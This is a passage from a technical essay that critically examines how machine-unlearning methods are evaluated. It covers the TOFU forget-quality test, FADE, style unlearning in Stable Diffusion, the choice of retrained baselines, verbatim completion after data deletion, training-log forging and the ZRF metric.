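The test then compares the two models' ratios over the whole forget set. For each model, a cumulative curve shows the share of questions whose ratio is at most $x$. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic $D$ is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. Maini and colleagues chose this test over ones that compare only means or medians, because two sets of ratios can have the same mean but very different distributions.

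The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Solving Maini and colleagues' formula for it, with $n$ questions for one model and $m$ for the other, gives

$$p = 2\exp\!\left(-2D^2\,\frac{nm}{n+m}\right),$$

capped at 1. This p-value is the forget quality that the previous section gave for LoKU. A high value means that the test can't tell the unlearned model from the retrained one, and below the usual threshold of 0.05 it can.

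Since the formula contains the number of questions, the same gap can pass or fail depending on the size of the task. With a gap of 0.2:

| Authors to forget | Questions | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.0007 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.0000002 |

The same effect appears in Maini and colleagues' results. They compared the original Llama-2-7B, before any unlearning, with the matching retrained model. The p-value was 0.0005 on the smallest task and about $10^{-19}$ on the largest. The formula implies that the gap $D$ was about 0.45 on the smallest task and 0.33 on the largest. So the original model was closer to the retrained one on the largest task, even though its forget quality there was about fifteen orders of magnitude worse. Forget quality therefore can't be compared across tasks of different sizes, and it would help if researchers also reported $D$.

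A high p-value on the small task isn't strong evidence of a match, either. Maini and colleagues checked their test on three retrained models, fine-tuned on 90%, 95% and 99% of the data. They compared each pair only on questions about authors left out of both models' fine-tuning data. The p-values ranged from 0.77 to 0.99, as one would hope. But the pair with the lowest value was compared on only 40 questions, where a p-value of 0.77 corresponds to a gap of about 0.15. With 400 questions, the same gap would give a p-value of about 0.0002. The best evidence comes from the pair compared on 200 questions, where a p-value of 0.87 corresponds to a gap of only about 0.06.

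They also compared the retrained models with plain Llama-2-7B, which was never trained on the TOFU authors and so had nothing to forget. They expected high p-values but got 0.17, 0.03 and 0.003 on the three tasks, and the last two are below the threshold. The plain model has not learned the style of TOFU's answers, and that difference apparently lowers the p-values, as differences in memory do.

The test also does not check whether the two models agree on any particular question. If the unlearned model has a low ratio for Montenegro's genre and a high one for her birthplace, and the retrained model has the reverse, the curves can still match. Opposite errors cancel here again, and even a very large forget set would not reveal them.

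### Broken models can score well

The truth ratio compares right answers with wrong ones, and a model that has lost its command of language may assign equally low probabilities to both. Maini and colleagues warned that such a model could achieve a high forget quality, so they also report *model utility*. Utility is the harmonic mean of nine measurements: the probability of the right answer, the word overlap and the truth ratio, each on questions about the remaining invented authors, about real authors and about general facts. The harmonic mean is near zero if any one of the nine is.

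The rows below show a clear case from the LoKU experiments, for the smallest task and adapters of rank 16. *Gradient ascent* reverses training to make the answers in the forget set less probable, and *gradient difference* combines it with ordinary training on the retain set. FILA, which LoKU also uses, chooses the adapter's starting values so that unlearning first changes the parameters that matter most to the forget set.

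| Llama-2-7B, 2 authors to forget | Forget quality | Utility | Word overlap, other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.0001 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| DPO | 0.0003 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| LoKU | 0.0007 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Gradient ascent with FILA | 0.016 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Gradient difference with FILA | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The model in the last row has by far the best forget quality of the nine methods in that comparison, and the only one above 0.05. But it is useless, because its replies about authors it should remember share 1% of their wording with the correct answers.

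A broken model can also score badly. With adapters of rank 8, the same method on the same task gave a forget quality of 0.000002 and again a utility of 0.00. Maini and colleagues' model with random parameters had a forget quality of 0.0005, no better than the original model. Once a model produces nonsense, its truth ratios seem to depend on how it broke, so its forget quality is not very informative. Reading forget quality and utility together catches these cases, as Maini and colleagues intended, but a leaderboard sorted by forget quality alone would rank the model in the last row at the top.

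### High scores on the wrong answers

Utility scores don't detect when a model works well but still remembers everything it was meant to forget. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used gradient ascent to make Llama-3.1-8B forget two TOFU authors. Forget quality, given as a base-10 logarithm where zero is perfect, rose from −20.73 for the original model to −5.03. Yet when asked about the parents of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, one of the two, the unlearned model repeated the forget set's answer word for word, saying that his father was a florist and his mother a game developer.

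The cause is the choice of reference answer, the fixed text that the test scores. The unlearned model's probabilities had become similar to the retrained model's on the paraphrases but were still very high on the original answers. When Cho and colleagues repeated the test with the original answers, forget quality dropped to −31.05. It also dropped on the largest task.

On the stated scale, −5.03 is a p-value of about 0.00001, so the test still firmly rejected this model. A reader who applied the 0.05 threshold would have reached the right verdict, and would be misled only by taking the rise as progress. The exact figures are also doubtful, because −31.05 can't be the base-10 logarithm of a p-value from 40 questions per model. With that many questions, the smallest p-value the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can give is about $10^{-23}$, when the two sets of ratios don't overlap at all. The recited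 answers are solid evidence whether or not these figures are right.

Adding more reference answers would narrow the gap, but Cho and colleagues point out that a model can express the same fact in so many ways that no list will contain them all.

### Comparing everything the models might say

Cho and colleagues' alternative lets the models supply the answers. Three of the group had also worked on LoKU, and LoKU's loss function is among the methods that fail their new test. They call the measure Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence, or FADE. For a prompt $c$, it is

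$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_R}\!\left[\log\frac{p_R(x\mid c)}{p_U(x\mid c)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_U}\!\left[\log\frac{p_U(x\mid c)}{p_R(x\mid c)}\right],$$

where $p_R$ is the retrained model's distribution over replies and $p_U$ the unlearned model's. For a language model, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Put a question about a forgotten author to the retrained model 100 times, letting chance pick each token according to the model's own probabilities.
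2. For each reply, compute its log-probability under the retrained model and under the unlearned model, subtract the second from the first, and average the differences.
3. Draw 100 replies from the unlearned model and do the same with the roles reversed.
4. Add the two averages. Neither can be negative in theory, but sampling noise can push an estimate below zero, so Cho and colleagues take absolute values before adding.

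FADE is the sum of the two KL divergences, one in each direction. In the first section's example, the retrained model gives historical fiction and romance 0.5 each and the unlearned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, so FADE is about 0.88 with natural logarithms. One direction uses replies from the retrained model to check whether the unlearned model still makes the guesses that an ignorant model would make. The other uses replies from the unlearned model to detect anything it produces that an ignorant model would not, including the facts it was supposed to forget.

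Cho and colleagues asked for the profession of the father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, one of the forgotten authors. The table gives the negative log-likelihood (minus the natural logarithm of the probability) of three of the answers that one retrained model produced. A value of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of about 0.4, and 20.6 to about one in a billion. The three retrained models differ only in their random seed. NPO is a gentler variant of gradient ascent.

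| "Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is..." | Retrained A | Retrained B | Retrained C | Gradient ascent | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a professional videographer | 1.2 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 1856 | 25.1 | 14.4 |
| a respected dermatologist in Taipei | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2112 | 29.9 | 20.6 |
| a dietitian | 3.4 | 7.2 | 10.6 | 1736 | 25.9 | 16.1 |

The retrained models make plausible guesses in the style of TOFU's answers. These guesses overlap a good deal, but model A gives "a dietitian" more than a thousand times the probability that model C does.

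The unlearned models hardly ever make such guesses. The one trained with gradient ascent repeated the word "narratives", and the one trained with LoKU's loss repeated "the". The NPO model rambled about hairdressers and electricians. The DPO model's most likely reply was a refusal, which the retrained model would almost never give. Its next most likely replies were two versions of the claim that the father is a civil engineer.

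As a baseline, Cho and colleagues measured FADE between retrained models with different seeds. Over all the questions, none of the five methods brought FADE down to that baseline on any of the three tasks. With DPO and NPO, FADE often levelled off far above it. With gradient ascent and gradient difference, FADE rose as unlearning went on. On the largest task, LoKU's loss came close to the best possible forget quality while keeping the model's utility, but its FADE was still far from the baseline.

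### Forgetting a painter's style

Cho and colleagues applied the same measure to image generators with UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of pictures that each show one object in one of 50 artistic styles. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5, a text-to-image model, on the whole benchmark to make the original model. They then used each of four methods to remove Monet, Picasso or Van Gogh. For Van Gogh, the benchmark's usual score is the percentage of pictures made in response to a Van Gogh prompt that a separate style classifier does not label as Van Gogh.

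| Van Gogh | Not labelled Van Gogh | FADE | Other styles recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 108.2 | 98% |
| Retrained model | 99% | 1.92 (between seeds) | 93% |
| EDiff | 98% | 327.8 | 66% |
| ESD | 100% | 209.4 | 72% |
| SalUn | 26% | 216.9 | 94% |
| SHS | 88% | 149.2 | 51% |

EDiff and ESD match the retrained model almost perfectly by the classifier's count. But all four methods moved the model further from the retrained one than it had been before unlearning, as measured by FADE, and the results for Monet and Picasso follow the same pattern.

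The reason for the disagreement is visible in the pictures. When Cho and colleagues asked the retrained models for a Van Gogh, they got a recognisable style that wasn't his, with a lot of brown and blue and wavy backgrounds. The style stayed much the same across objects and random seeds. EDiff and ESD produced pictures with hardly any style, because both methods train the model to treat a prompt for the unwanted style like a prompt with no style, or no prompt at all. Anyone who tries several painters and gets a plain picture only for Van Gogh can tell whom the model was meant to forget, which is the Streisand effect again. The classifier's score doesn't reflect this because it only measures whether the unwanted style is missing.

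These FADE values rest on an approximation. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from noise and removing it step by step, and computing the exact probability of a finished picture is too expensive. Cho and colleagues instead add known noise $\epsilon$ to a picture at 100 different strengths $t$, and ask each model to predict the noise. The model with the smaller squared error counts as the one that finds the picture more probable:

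$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\log\frac{p_R(x)}{p_U(x)}\right] \approx \mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma_t\Big(\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_U(\tilde x_t,t)\rVert^2-\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_R(\tilde x_t,t)\rVert^2\Big).$$

Here $\tilde x_t$ is the noisy picture, $\epsilon_U$ and $\epsilon_R$ are the two models' predictions, and the weights $\gamma_t$ depend on the noise schedule. The prediction error is tied to a bound on the log-probability, not to the log-probability itself, so the approximation assumes that the bound is about equally loose for both models. It also leaves out a term for the last denoising step, assuming that this term is about the same for both. Cho and colleagues defend these assumptions by arguing that the models share an architecture and most of their training data. That argument is reasonable for two retrained models, but less so for the deliberately altered models in the last four rows.

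The retrained models are also not an exact match for comparison, because they were trained without any of the three painters, while each unlearned model had to forget only one. This probably matters little for pictures in the style of Van Gogh, and it can hardly explain a difference between 2 and 200.

### How far to trust FADE

FADE requires a retrained model, and its baseline requires several. Cho and colleagues don't rely on a fixed list of answers, but they still use a fixed list of questions, so FADE covers only those prompts. A low FADE on TOFU's questions would not show whether the unlearned model still gives a fact about Al-Kuwaiti when someone asks in another language.

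FADE has no upper limit, so its values are hard to interpret. For the model in the first section that always answers "romance", FADE is infinite. With real models, the worst replies dominate the average. In the table of guesses about the father, the values are around 1,800 for gradient ascent and around 16 for DPO, yet both mean that the model will practically never make that guess. So the ranking of methods by FADE may mostly reflect how severely each model collapsed. The JS divergence, which stays between 0 and 1, can be estimated from the same samples and probabilities. All the collapsed models would score about equally badly on it, which seems fairer.

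The likelihoods reported for the collapsed models also have a problem. Cho and colleagues say that the model treated with gradient ascent gave the same output in all 100 attempts, yet they list that output's negative log-likelihood under the same model as 100.5. An output that appears every time must have a probability close to 1, so its negative log-likelihood should be close to 0. Low-precision arithmetic might explain the discrepancy, but whatever the cause, the very large FADE values are rough.

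A high FADE shows that a model differs from a retrained one, not that it retains any knowledge of the subject. Cho and colleagues conclude that current methods obscure knowledge instead of removing it, and the recited answers about Al-Kuwaiti that they report support this for gradient ascent on two authors. But a model that can only repeat "narratives" also has an enormous FADE, and finding out whether any knowledge is left in it requires examining its internal features or training it further. In the Van Gogh table, the original model, which paints Van Gogh every time it is asked, has a lower FADE than any of the models that unlearned him. That ordering is useful to someone who wants the influence of the training pictures removed, because it shows how much the unlearned models differ from one that never saw those pictures, but a painter who only wants the model to stop imitating her would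 still choose ESD.

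## When does a retrained model mislead?

All the comparisons in the previous section treat the retrained model as the right answer. That assumption can fail even when researchers retrain the model honestly and without mistakes.

### Retraining by another recipe

The seed baseline allows for differences that arise by chance, but not for those that come from developers' choices, such as the batch size (the number of examples a model processes before each parameter update). If developers retrain on the retain set with a different batch size, a sensitive enough test will find that the new model differs from the first retrained model, even though neither remembers the forget set.

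Ribero and colleagues demonstrated this with small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Their forget set was ten images chosen at random. They produced 5,000 models by each method, split them into ten groups of 500, and compared each group with 500 retrained models. The comparison used ten numbers from each model, apparently its scores for the ten classes.

Their *kernel tests* start from a similarity score between two models' numbers, $x$ and $y$:

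$$k(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{\gamma^2}\right)$$

The score is 1 when the numbers are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a speed set by $\gamma$. If two groups of models come from the same distribution, models from different groups should be as similar on average as models from the same group. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far this fails:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y),$$

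where $x$ and $x'$ are drawn from $P$, and $y$ and $y'$ from $Q$. To see whether a value is larger than chance would produce, one pools the two groups, shuffles the models into two new groups many times, and recomputes the MMD each time. The test rejects a match if the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones. Ribero and colleagues also used the similarity scores to estimate the hockey-stick divergence, which can include a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

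The table shows how often their tests rejected each kind of model. *Pruning* disables the neurons that are most active on the forget set. *Selective synaptic dampening* (SSD) weakens parameters that matter to the forget set but not to the retain set. The random-label method trains the model on the images in the forget set with random labels and then on the retain set.

| | Differs from retrained, $\varepsilon=0$ | Differs from retrained, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Closer to original than to retrained |
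|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained, half the steps | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Retrained, double the batch size | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Further training on the retain set | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| SSD | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Random labels | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With no tolerance, the hockey-stick and MMD tests rejected every model, including both kinds of legitimately retrained model. With a tolerance of 0.1, the results were almost the opposite of what they should have been. The test always rejected the models retrained for half as many steps but seldom rejected the pruned ones. This is probably because ten images out of tens of thousands hardly change a model, whereas halving the training changes it a lot.

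The last column shows their remedy, a test on three groups of models. It asks whether the unlearned models are closer to the retrained models or to the original ones, and rejects the unlearning method if

$$\mathrm{MMD}(\text{unlearned}, \text{retrained}) > \mathrm{MMD}(\text{unlearned}, \text{original})$$

by more than chance would explain. Both kinds of retrained model now pass, and pruning and SSD fail. (Ribero and colleagues used simplified versions of the unlearning methods and warn against ranking the methods by these results.)

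This is a much weaker standard than matching the retrained model. An unlearned model can pass if it has moved only slightly more than halfway from the original to the retrained model. A model that unlearning has badly damaged may be far from both and still pass because it is slightly further from the original. Because the test's null hypothesis is that unlearning succeeded, a researcher who compares only a few models is more likely to get a pass.

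The two-group test can also be defended, because exact unlearning is defined relative to one training procedure, and training for half as many steps is a different procedure. But a person who wants her data removed doesn't care about the batch size, and unlearning itself adds training steps that no retrained model went through. A practical compromise would be to retrain with several recipes that the developer might reasonably have used, and to treat the distances between those models as a wider version of the seed baseline. Ribero and colleagues suggest a more ambitious test of whether the unlearned model matches any model that some training procedure could produce from the retain set, but they say that nobody yet has a practical way to do this.

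### The order of training

Developers usually train a language model in stages, for example on web text, then on instructions, then on refusals of harmful requests. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that training in stages makes the retrained model an ill-posed target for *local* unlearning methods, which compute their updates from the forget set alone. Gradient ascent is the simplest example of a local method.

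They prove a theorem about linear regression with more parameters than training examples. One model trains on dataset A and then on B, and another on B and then on A. In each stage the model fits the new data, with a penalty for moving away from its previous parameters. Both models then unlearn the same $k$ examples by gradient ascent on the squared error. If $\Delta_0$ is the difference between their parameters before unlearning, the difference after $t$ steps is

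$$\Delta_t = \left(I + \tfrac{2\eta}{k}X^\top X\right)^{t}\Delta_0,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\eta$ is the step size and $X$ contains the inputs of the forgotten examples. Each step stretches the difference in every direction that those inputs cover. The gap between the two models' predictions therefore grows exponentially, and after enough steps they can't both be close to the same retrained model.

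Suppose the correct value for a single forgotten example is 2. One model predicts 2.1, a second predicts 1.9, and a retrained model would predict 3. If each step of gradient ascent enlarges the error by 10%, after 24 steps the first model predicts about 3, matching the retrained model, and the second predicts about 1. Each step moves the second model further from the retrained model's prediction, because gradient ascent only pushes predictions away from the correct value in the direction they already err.

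The theorem describes only what happens after many steps, and by then gradient ascent has usually ruined both models. It also assumes one retrained model as the target for both. But if "the same recipe" includes the order of the stages, the model trained on A first and the model trained on B first have different retrained counterparts. So the theorem shows that a method that ignores a model's history can't reach one common target from every history, not that the target is undefined.

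Yu and colleagues' experiments avoid both problems. They fine-tuned five language models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, in four stages: following instructions, the TOFU authors, school mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The refusal stage came first, second, third or last, while the other three always kept the same order. They then made each model unlearn the refusals in one pass over the refusal data. Without the refusal stage, all four sequences are identical, so the four versions of each model have the same retrained counterpart.

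The table shows how far gradient ascent reduced the average log-probability of refusals such as "Sorry, I can not assist you".

| Position of the refusal stage | Llama 3.2, 1B | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen2.5, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.9 | 14.9 | 0.1 |
| Second | 5.3 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| Third | 6.3 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Last | 0.2 | 2.9 | −0.9 |

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, assuming natural logarithms, refusals became nearly three million times less probable if the model had learned them first, but only about 18 times less probable if it had learned them last. In the Qwen model that had learned them last, refusals became more probable. Yu and colleagues call the slow forgetting of recently learned material a *recency effect*. It appears in their results for 13 of the 15 combinations of model and unlearning method. Side effects also depended on the order of learning. For the 13-billion-parameter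 Llama, the change in accuracy on school mathematics problems differed by up to 24 percentage points between orders.

In a smaller experiment, they taught a Llama model two differently worded unsafe replies to each of 40 prompts, plus a refusal, in six different orders. They then used gradient ascent on one of the two wordings. With four of the orders, only that wording became improbable, but with the other two, both unsafe replies became less probable than the refusal. A researcher who had tried only one order could have concluded that gradient ascent removes paraphrases or that it doesn't, depending on the order.

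Yu and colleagues did not produce a retrained model, so they can't say which of the four models came closest to it. They also trained only one model per order, so some of the differences may be due to the seed, though the recency effect is too regular for the seed to explain it fully. The recency effect also raises a doubt about TOFU, in which researchers unlearn fictional authors straight after fine-tuning on them. A method that works slowly on TOFU might work much faster, or do more damage, on a model that has gone through other training since the fine-tuning. The theorem does not cover methods that also use the retain set, or that prepare for unlearning during the original training.

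### Text that comes back after deletion

A retrained model can also reproduce the very material that the researchers removed. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, measured how often this happens:

1. They trained language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.
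2. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 25, always choosing the most probable token. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 passages.
3. They deleted every exact copy of these 50-token passages from the training data.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on what was left and repeated the check.

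The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages word for word. Liu and colleagues then deleted more aggressively, removing any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the passages. Models trained on the remaining text still completed about 1% of the passages. The stricter filter removed 31% of the training data, compared with about 0.05% for removing exact copies.

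One of the returning passages comes from a genealogy website and is about the origins and coat of arms of the Irish McSweeney family. The site presumably has the same page for thousands of other surnames, so a model can fill in the template without having seen the McSweeney page. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for a random sample of the returning passages and found near-copies of every one. The passages that remained after the strictest filter were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes the same exact-deletion test on another model, OLMo-2-1B, where many of the memorised texts were software licences and other boilerplate.

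The 40% is therefore a share of passages that a model had already memorised, often because they occurred in many versions, so a model couldn't necessarily reconstruct 40% of other deleted text. The error is also arguably in the choice of forget set, which left out near-copies that belonged in it. The retrained model correctly shows what a model learns from the remaining data, including those near-copies.

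But this defence requires someone to find all the near-copies, and Liu and colleagues show how badly a matching rule can fail at this. They took recent texts that the models could hardly have seen, such as an excerpt from a *New York Times* article, and made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. In some versions they replaced every second token with a random one. No two consecutive tokens of the original survived, so a developer searching the training data for shared phrases would have found nothing to delete. Yet even a model with half a billion parameters, fine-tuned on these versions, could complete one of the texts word for word.

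Facts are harder to find than phrases because two texts can state the same fact without sharing any words. In Bogen and colleagues' Mickey Mouse example, as with the McSweeney page, a model can still learn the material from the retain set. Liu and colleagues conclude that unlearning alone may not stop a model from generating a particular text, even if it amounts to full retraining.

### The same weights from different data

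In the cases above, the researchers knew which data they had used, but someone who asks a company to delete her record has to rely on the company's word or on evidence it supplies. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that the model's weights can't serve as that evidence, because training could have produced the same weights with or without her record.

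They compare a model to a Lego castle built from borrowed bricks. If two friends have lent you identical bricks and one wants his back, you can give him the other friend's unused brick and leave the castle alone. *Forging* extends this trick to bricks that are not identical. A company that keeps a log of its training has the parameters $w_t$ before each step and the batch of $b$ examples used in that step, which changed the parameters to

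$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\nabla L(w_t, x_i).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, and its gradient $\nabla L$ shows how the loss on example $x_i$ changes with the parameters. For each batch that contains the record, the company looks for a batch without it that gives almost the same average gradient, and logs that batch instead. An auditor who recomputes each step has to allow a small error, because different hardware rounds numbers differently. If every forged step stays within that error, the logged steps form a valid training run that never used the record and ends in exactly the weights the company already had.

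Such batches exist because the average update varies little from one large batch to another. If $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of the update from a single example, the chance that the update from a batch of $b$ examples lies at least $\varepsilon$ from the mean update is at most $\sigma^2/(b\varepsilon^2)$. Thudi and colleagues use this bound to prove that, for any allowed error above zero, the probability that one dataset can forge another approaches 1 as the batches get larger. They assume that both datasets come from the same distribution and that training runs have a limited length. The proof shows that forgeable datasets exist but does not describe them.

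They also tried forging individual training steps, though not a complete log, on a small classifier of handwritten digits. For each sampled step that used a given image, they drew many random batches without that image and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the distance between the true and forged parameters was about $10^{-6}$.

That error is tiny, but one image also contributes very little to a step. With the paper's learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 1,000, an image whose gradient has length 0.1 moves the parameters by $10^{-6}$. A forged step can therefore satisfy an auditor even if it leaves out the image's entire contribution.

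Thudi and colleagues conclude that one cannot define unlearning by a model's parameters. Their argument refutes the idea that a model has unlearned an example if *some* training run without it could have produced the same weights, but the formal definition in the first section is stricter. It compares the probabilities of outcomes when batches are picked at random, and a run with carefully selected batches may be possible but would almost never happen by chance. Suppose 90% of models trained with a record recite it, and one in a million trained without it do. If a company's model recites the record, the company has almost certainly not removed the record's influence, even if its log is flawless.

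Forging is thus more of a problem for proving deletion to others than for measuring it. Researchers who retrain a model themselves know what went into it. An outsider needs evidence about the process, and Thudi and colleagues recommend that companies use training and unlearning procedures that an auditor can check while they run. Forging also makes it risky to accept a match with any model that some procedure could produce from the retain set, as Ribero and colleagues suggest. If the procedure can use hand-picked batches, the original model might qualify.

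### A private record and a dangerous subject

Suppose a company has trained a model on a medical record that says a patient has diabetes, and the patient asks the company to remove the record. The company also wants the model to forget how to grow a dangerous pathogen, so it puts 40 laboratory manuals in the forget set. The retain set still contains textbooks and papers that cover most of the same steps. The figures below are invented.

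| | Probability given to the patient's diagnosis | Correct answers about the pathogen (four options) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.95 | 80% |
| Retrained model | 0.10 | 70% |
| Unlearned model A | 0.10 | 70% |
| Unlearned model B | 0.00 | 25% |

Model A is the right one for the patient. The retrained model sometimes guesses her diagnosis because diabetes is common, and removing her record can't change that. Model B is worse for her because its zero stands out among other patients' 0.10s and so reveals her diagnosis, an example of the Streisand effect. The retrained model would be a poor target only if her diagnosis also appeared in the retain set, such as in a newspaper article. The company would then have to add the article to the forget set and retrain again.

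For the pathogen, model A matches the retrained model just as well, but it fails because its users can still learn most of what the company wanted to withhold. Model B scores no better than random guessing, as the company wanted, but a comparison with this retrained model would count that as a large overshoot. The retrained model is still informative because it shows that the manuals accounted for only 10 of the 80 percentage points, so removing their influence alone could not have made the model safe.

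To judge model B, the company could compare it with a model whose training data also excluded the textbooks and papers, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology. Or it could skip the comparison and set a limit on what model B may answer.

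## Can forgetting be scored without retraining?

An evaluator without a retrained model needs another reference for how a model ignorant of the subject would behave. Researchers have tried a network with random parameters, the original model's behaviour on examples outside its training data, and the language model as it was before fine-tuning. All three take little computation, but an evaluator who uses one has to assume that the retrained model would have behaved similarly, and that assumption suits some forget sets better than others.

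### The zero retrain forgetting metric

Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, proposed the zero retrain forgetting metric (ZRF), which compares the unlearned model with an untrained network. The evaluator runs each example in the forget set through both, computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two outputs, averages over the forget set and subtracts the result from 1:

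$$\mathrm{ZRF} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{JS}\big(M(x_i),\,T(x_i)\big)$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the examples in the forget set, $M$ gives the unlearned model's probabilities for the classes, and $T$ gives those of the randomly initialised network.

Suppose there are ten classes and the random network gives each a probability of 0.1. If the unlearned model does the same, the divergence is zero and ZRF is 1. If the unlearned model is instead certain of one class, the average of the two distributions gives that class 0.55 and each of the others 0.05. With base-2 logarithms the divergence is then

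$$\tfrac12\Big(\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.55}\Big) + \tfrac12\Big(0.1\log_2\tfrac{0.1}{0.55} + 0.9\log_2\tfrac{0.1}{0.05}\Big) \approx 0.76,$$

so ZRF is about 0.24. With natural logarithms it is about 0.47.

This calculation does not use the correct label, so a model that is certain a cat is a cat scores 0.24, and so does one that is certain it is a truck. ZRF therefore measures how random the outputs are, not whether the model can still give the right answer. If a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.19 and each of the other nine 0.09, its output is nearly random and its ZRF is 0.99, but it always picks the correct class.

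### Choosing a target

Chundawat and colleagues say that neither 0 nor 1 is a good ZRF score. In their example, the forget set is the Boeing aircraft in a class of aeroplanes. A model retrained without them would still classify most Boeings as aeroplanes, because it has learned what aeroplanes look like from the others. An unlearned model that always calls a Boeing an animal has learned to be consistently wrong, and they put its score at about 0, though the formula can't go below 0.24 with a uniform random network and ten classes. A model that gives every class the same probability scores 1, but it doesn't behave like the retrained model either.

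So the right target is the retrained model's ZRF, which depends on the model, the dataset and the forget set. When there is no retrained model, Chundawat and colleagues suggest using the ZRF on a test set. They reason that the model has never learned anything specific about the test examples, so it responds to them as it would to perfectly forgotten ones.

Their main experiments do include retrained models, which provide the target values. They merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures, into 20 broad ones such as "people". Each forget set was one of the original classes. The table gives two of their results for ResNet18, a common image classifier. The last row for each forget set gives the probability, as estimated by a membership inference attack, that the pictures were in the training data.

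| | | Original | Retrained | Unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | Accuracy on forget set | 82% | 3% | 2% |
| | ZRF | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| | Membership attack | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Baby | Accuracy on forget set | 93% | 82% | 77% |
| | ZRF | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| | Membership attack | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.58 |

The retrained model can still classify babies as people because its training data included boys, girls, men and women. Rockets share their broad class with tanks and tractors, which look nothing like them, so the retrained model almost never classifies rockets correctly. The target is therefore 0.93 for rockets and 0.87 for babies.

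The unlearned models come close to the retrained ones in accuracy, but their ZRF scores are higher in both cases, and in all ten combinations of forget set and architecture in that comparison. The unlearned model still classifies 77% of the babies as people, yet its ZRF is 0.98, compared with 0.87 for the retrained model. With natural logarithms, and with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other 19 classes, these scores correspond to top-class probabilities of about 0.17 and 0.47. So the unlearned model mostly gives the same answers as the retrained model but with far less confidence, and anyone who sees the probabilities could notice this, as in the Streisand effect. The unlearned model's attack figures are also well below the retrained model's, which supports the same conclusion.

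Chundawat and colleagues nevertheless write that ZRF "should increase on forget set after unlearning", and they present the rise from 0.87 to 0.99 for rockets as a sign of effective forgetting. Their explanation of the target implies that 0.93 would have been better. Anyone who ranks methods by how much ZRF increases will prefer the one with the most random outputs, even if it is far past the target.

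### Matching the score without matching the outputs

An unlearned model can match the retrained model's ZRF exactly and still give different outputs. Chundawat and colleagues also trained a network to recognise six activities from the phone sensors of 30 people, then made it forget one person. They varied how long unlearning lasted and how much of the retain set it used. The retrained model's ZRF was 0.71 or 0.72, and it recognised 99% of the forgotten person's activities, presumably because people move in similar ways.

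| Passes | Share of retain set used | Accuracy on forget set | ZRF | JS divergence from retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 30% | 94% | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 100% | 90% | 0.87 | 0.04 |

They recommend the middle setting because its ZRF matches the retrained model's. But the first setting gives outputs closer to the retrained model's, even though its ZRF is well below the retrained model's. This can happen because ZRF only measures the distance from a random output, and two outputs can be equally far from random and still differ from each other.

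Another mismatch appears when a model has to forget an entire class. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a retrained ResNet18 never classified the forgotten class correctly, because no training example had that label. The unlearned model was right 4% of the time after forgetting one class and 10% after forgetting two. Chundawat and colleagues attribute this to the random network, which gives every class a probability of about 10%, and consider it a protection for privacy. To get a perfect ZRF, the unlearned model has to match those roughly equal probabilities on the forgotten examples, whereas a retrained model would give the missing class hardly any probability.

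The published scores are also hard to reproduce from the formula. In the 20-class experiment, a fully certain output should score 0.41 with natural logarithms or 0.15 with base-2 logarithms. But another original model, a vision transformer, scored 0.91 while classifying 98% of rockets correctly. To score that high, it would typically have to give its top class a probability of only about 0.4, which is surprisingly low for such an accurate model. The activity recogniser's scores fit the formula better. With six classes and natural logarithms, a fully certain output scores 0.55, and the original model scored between 0.56 and 0.58. The paper doesn't specify the base of the logarithm or explain why the image classifiers score so high, so it is risky to compare ZRF values between papers unless they used the same code.

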